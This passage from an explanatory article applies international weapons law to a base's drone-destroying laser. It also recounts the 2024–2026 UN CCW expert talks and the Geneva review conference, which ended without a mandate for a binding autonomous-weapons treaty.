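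The base's laser is legal under this rule because its designers built it to damage drones. The protocol exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment, but it requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training, against causing permanent blindness. If a beam that could injure eyes up to 30 kilometres away passes the drone and blinds a farmer, the base has not used a banned weapon. But it may have broken the protocol's duty, or the rules on proportionality and precautions, if it could have foreseen and avoided the injury.

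A software update could make a lawful laser unlawful. If the update added a mode that detected faces and burned retinas, the military would have redesigned the weapon to blind. A mode that only dazzled people temporarily would fall outside the ban on blinding lasers, but the laser would still be an autonomous weapon aimed at people, which the ICRC wants to prohibit.

A laser that sets fire to a drone's battery is not an incendiary weapon under Protocol III. The protocol covers weapons that burn through a chemical reaction in a substance delivered to the target, and a laser delivers only light.

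### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the same convention, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

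The drafts became weaker in some respects. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the July draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people. In the final week, the chair also removed a paragraph because some states rejected the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He explained this in a session recorded in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

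For the base, much depends on how an autonomous weapon is defined. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the definition is based on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A laser built for defence is therefore not exempt. The chair's distinction between a specific group of targets and a class of targets closely matches the one in the Pentagon's directive, so a laser that selects its own targets from all drones of a certain class is an autonomous weapon under both.

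The role of a weapon's effects is less clear. The talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, a term that could be read to exclude a laser that destroys only drones. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations argued in 2025 that the word "lethal" was unnecessary, because the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality and autonomous weapons can also damage objects. The chair said in September that one part of the definition is based on a system's effects, but that the definition as a whole includes any system that has the relevant capability when someone uses it.

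Neither the ICRC's proposals nor the chair's account of the agreed text sets lighter duties for weapons with smaller side effects. The ICRC distinguishes weapons aimed at people from those aimed at objects, and predictable effects from unpredictable ones. The July draft likewise prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. That test could be harder to meet with a microwave weapon than with a gun, which may do more damage but has more predictable effects.

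States also disagree about what the agreed text means. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the group that the text creates no new obligations and does not necessarily reflect settled customary law. It also said the text permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person has already authorised. On that reading, the base's commander could set a sector and a time and let the laser fire. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

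The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

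About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters. Since one objection can block a decision, any text that emerges by 2028 will need the consent of countries that are developing these weapons. Until then, the base's laser is subject to the same existing law as its gun.
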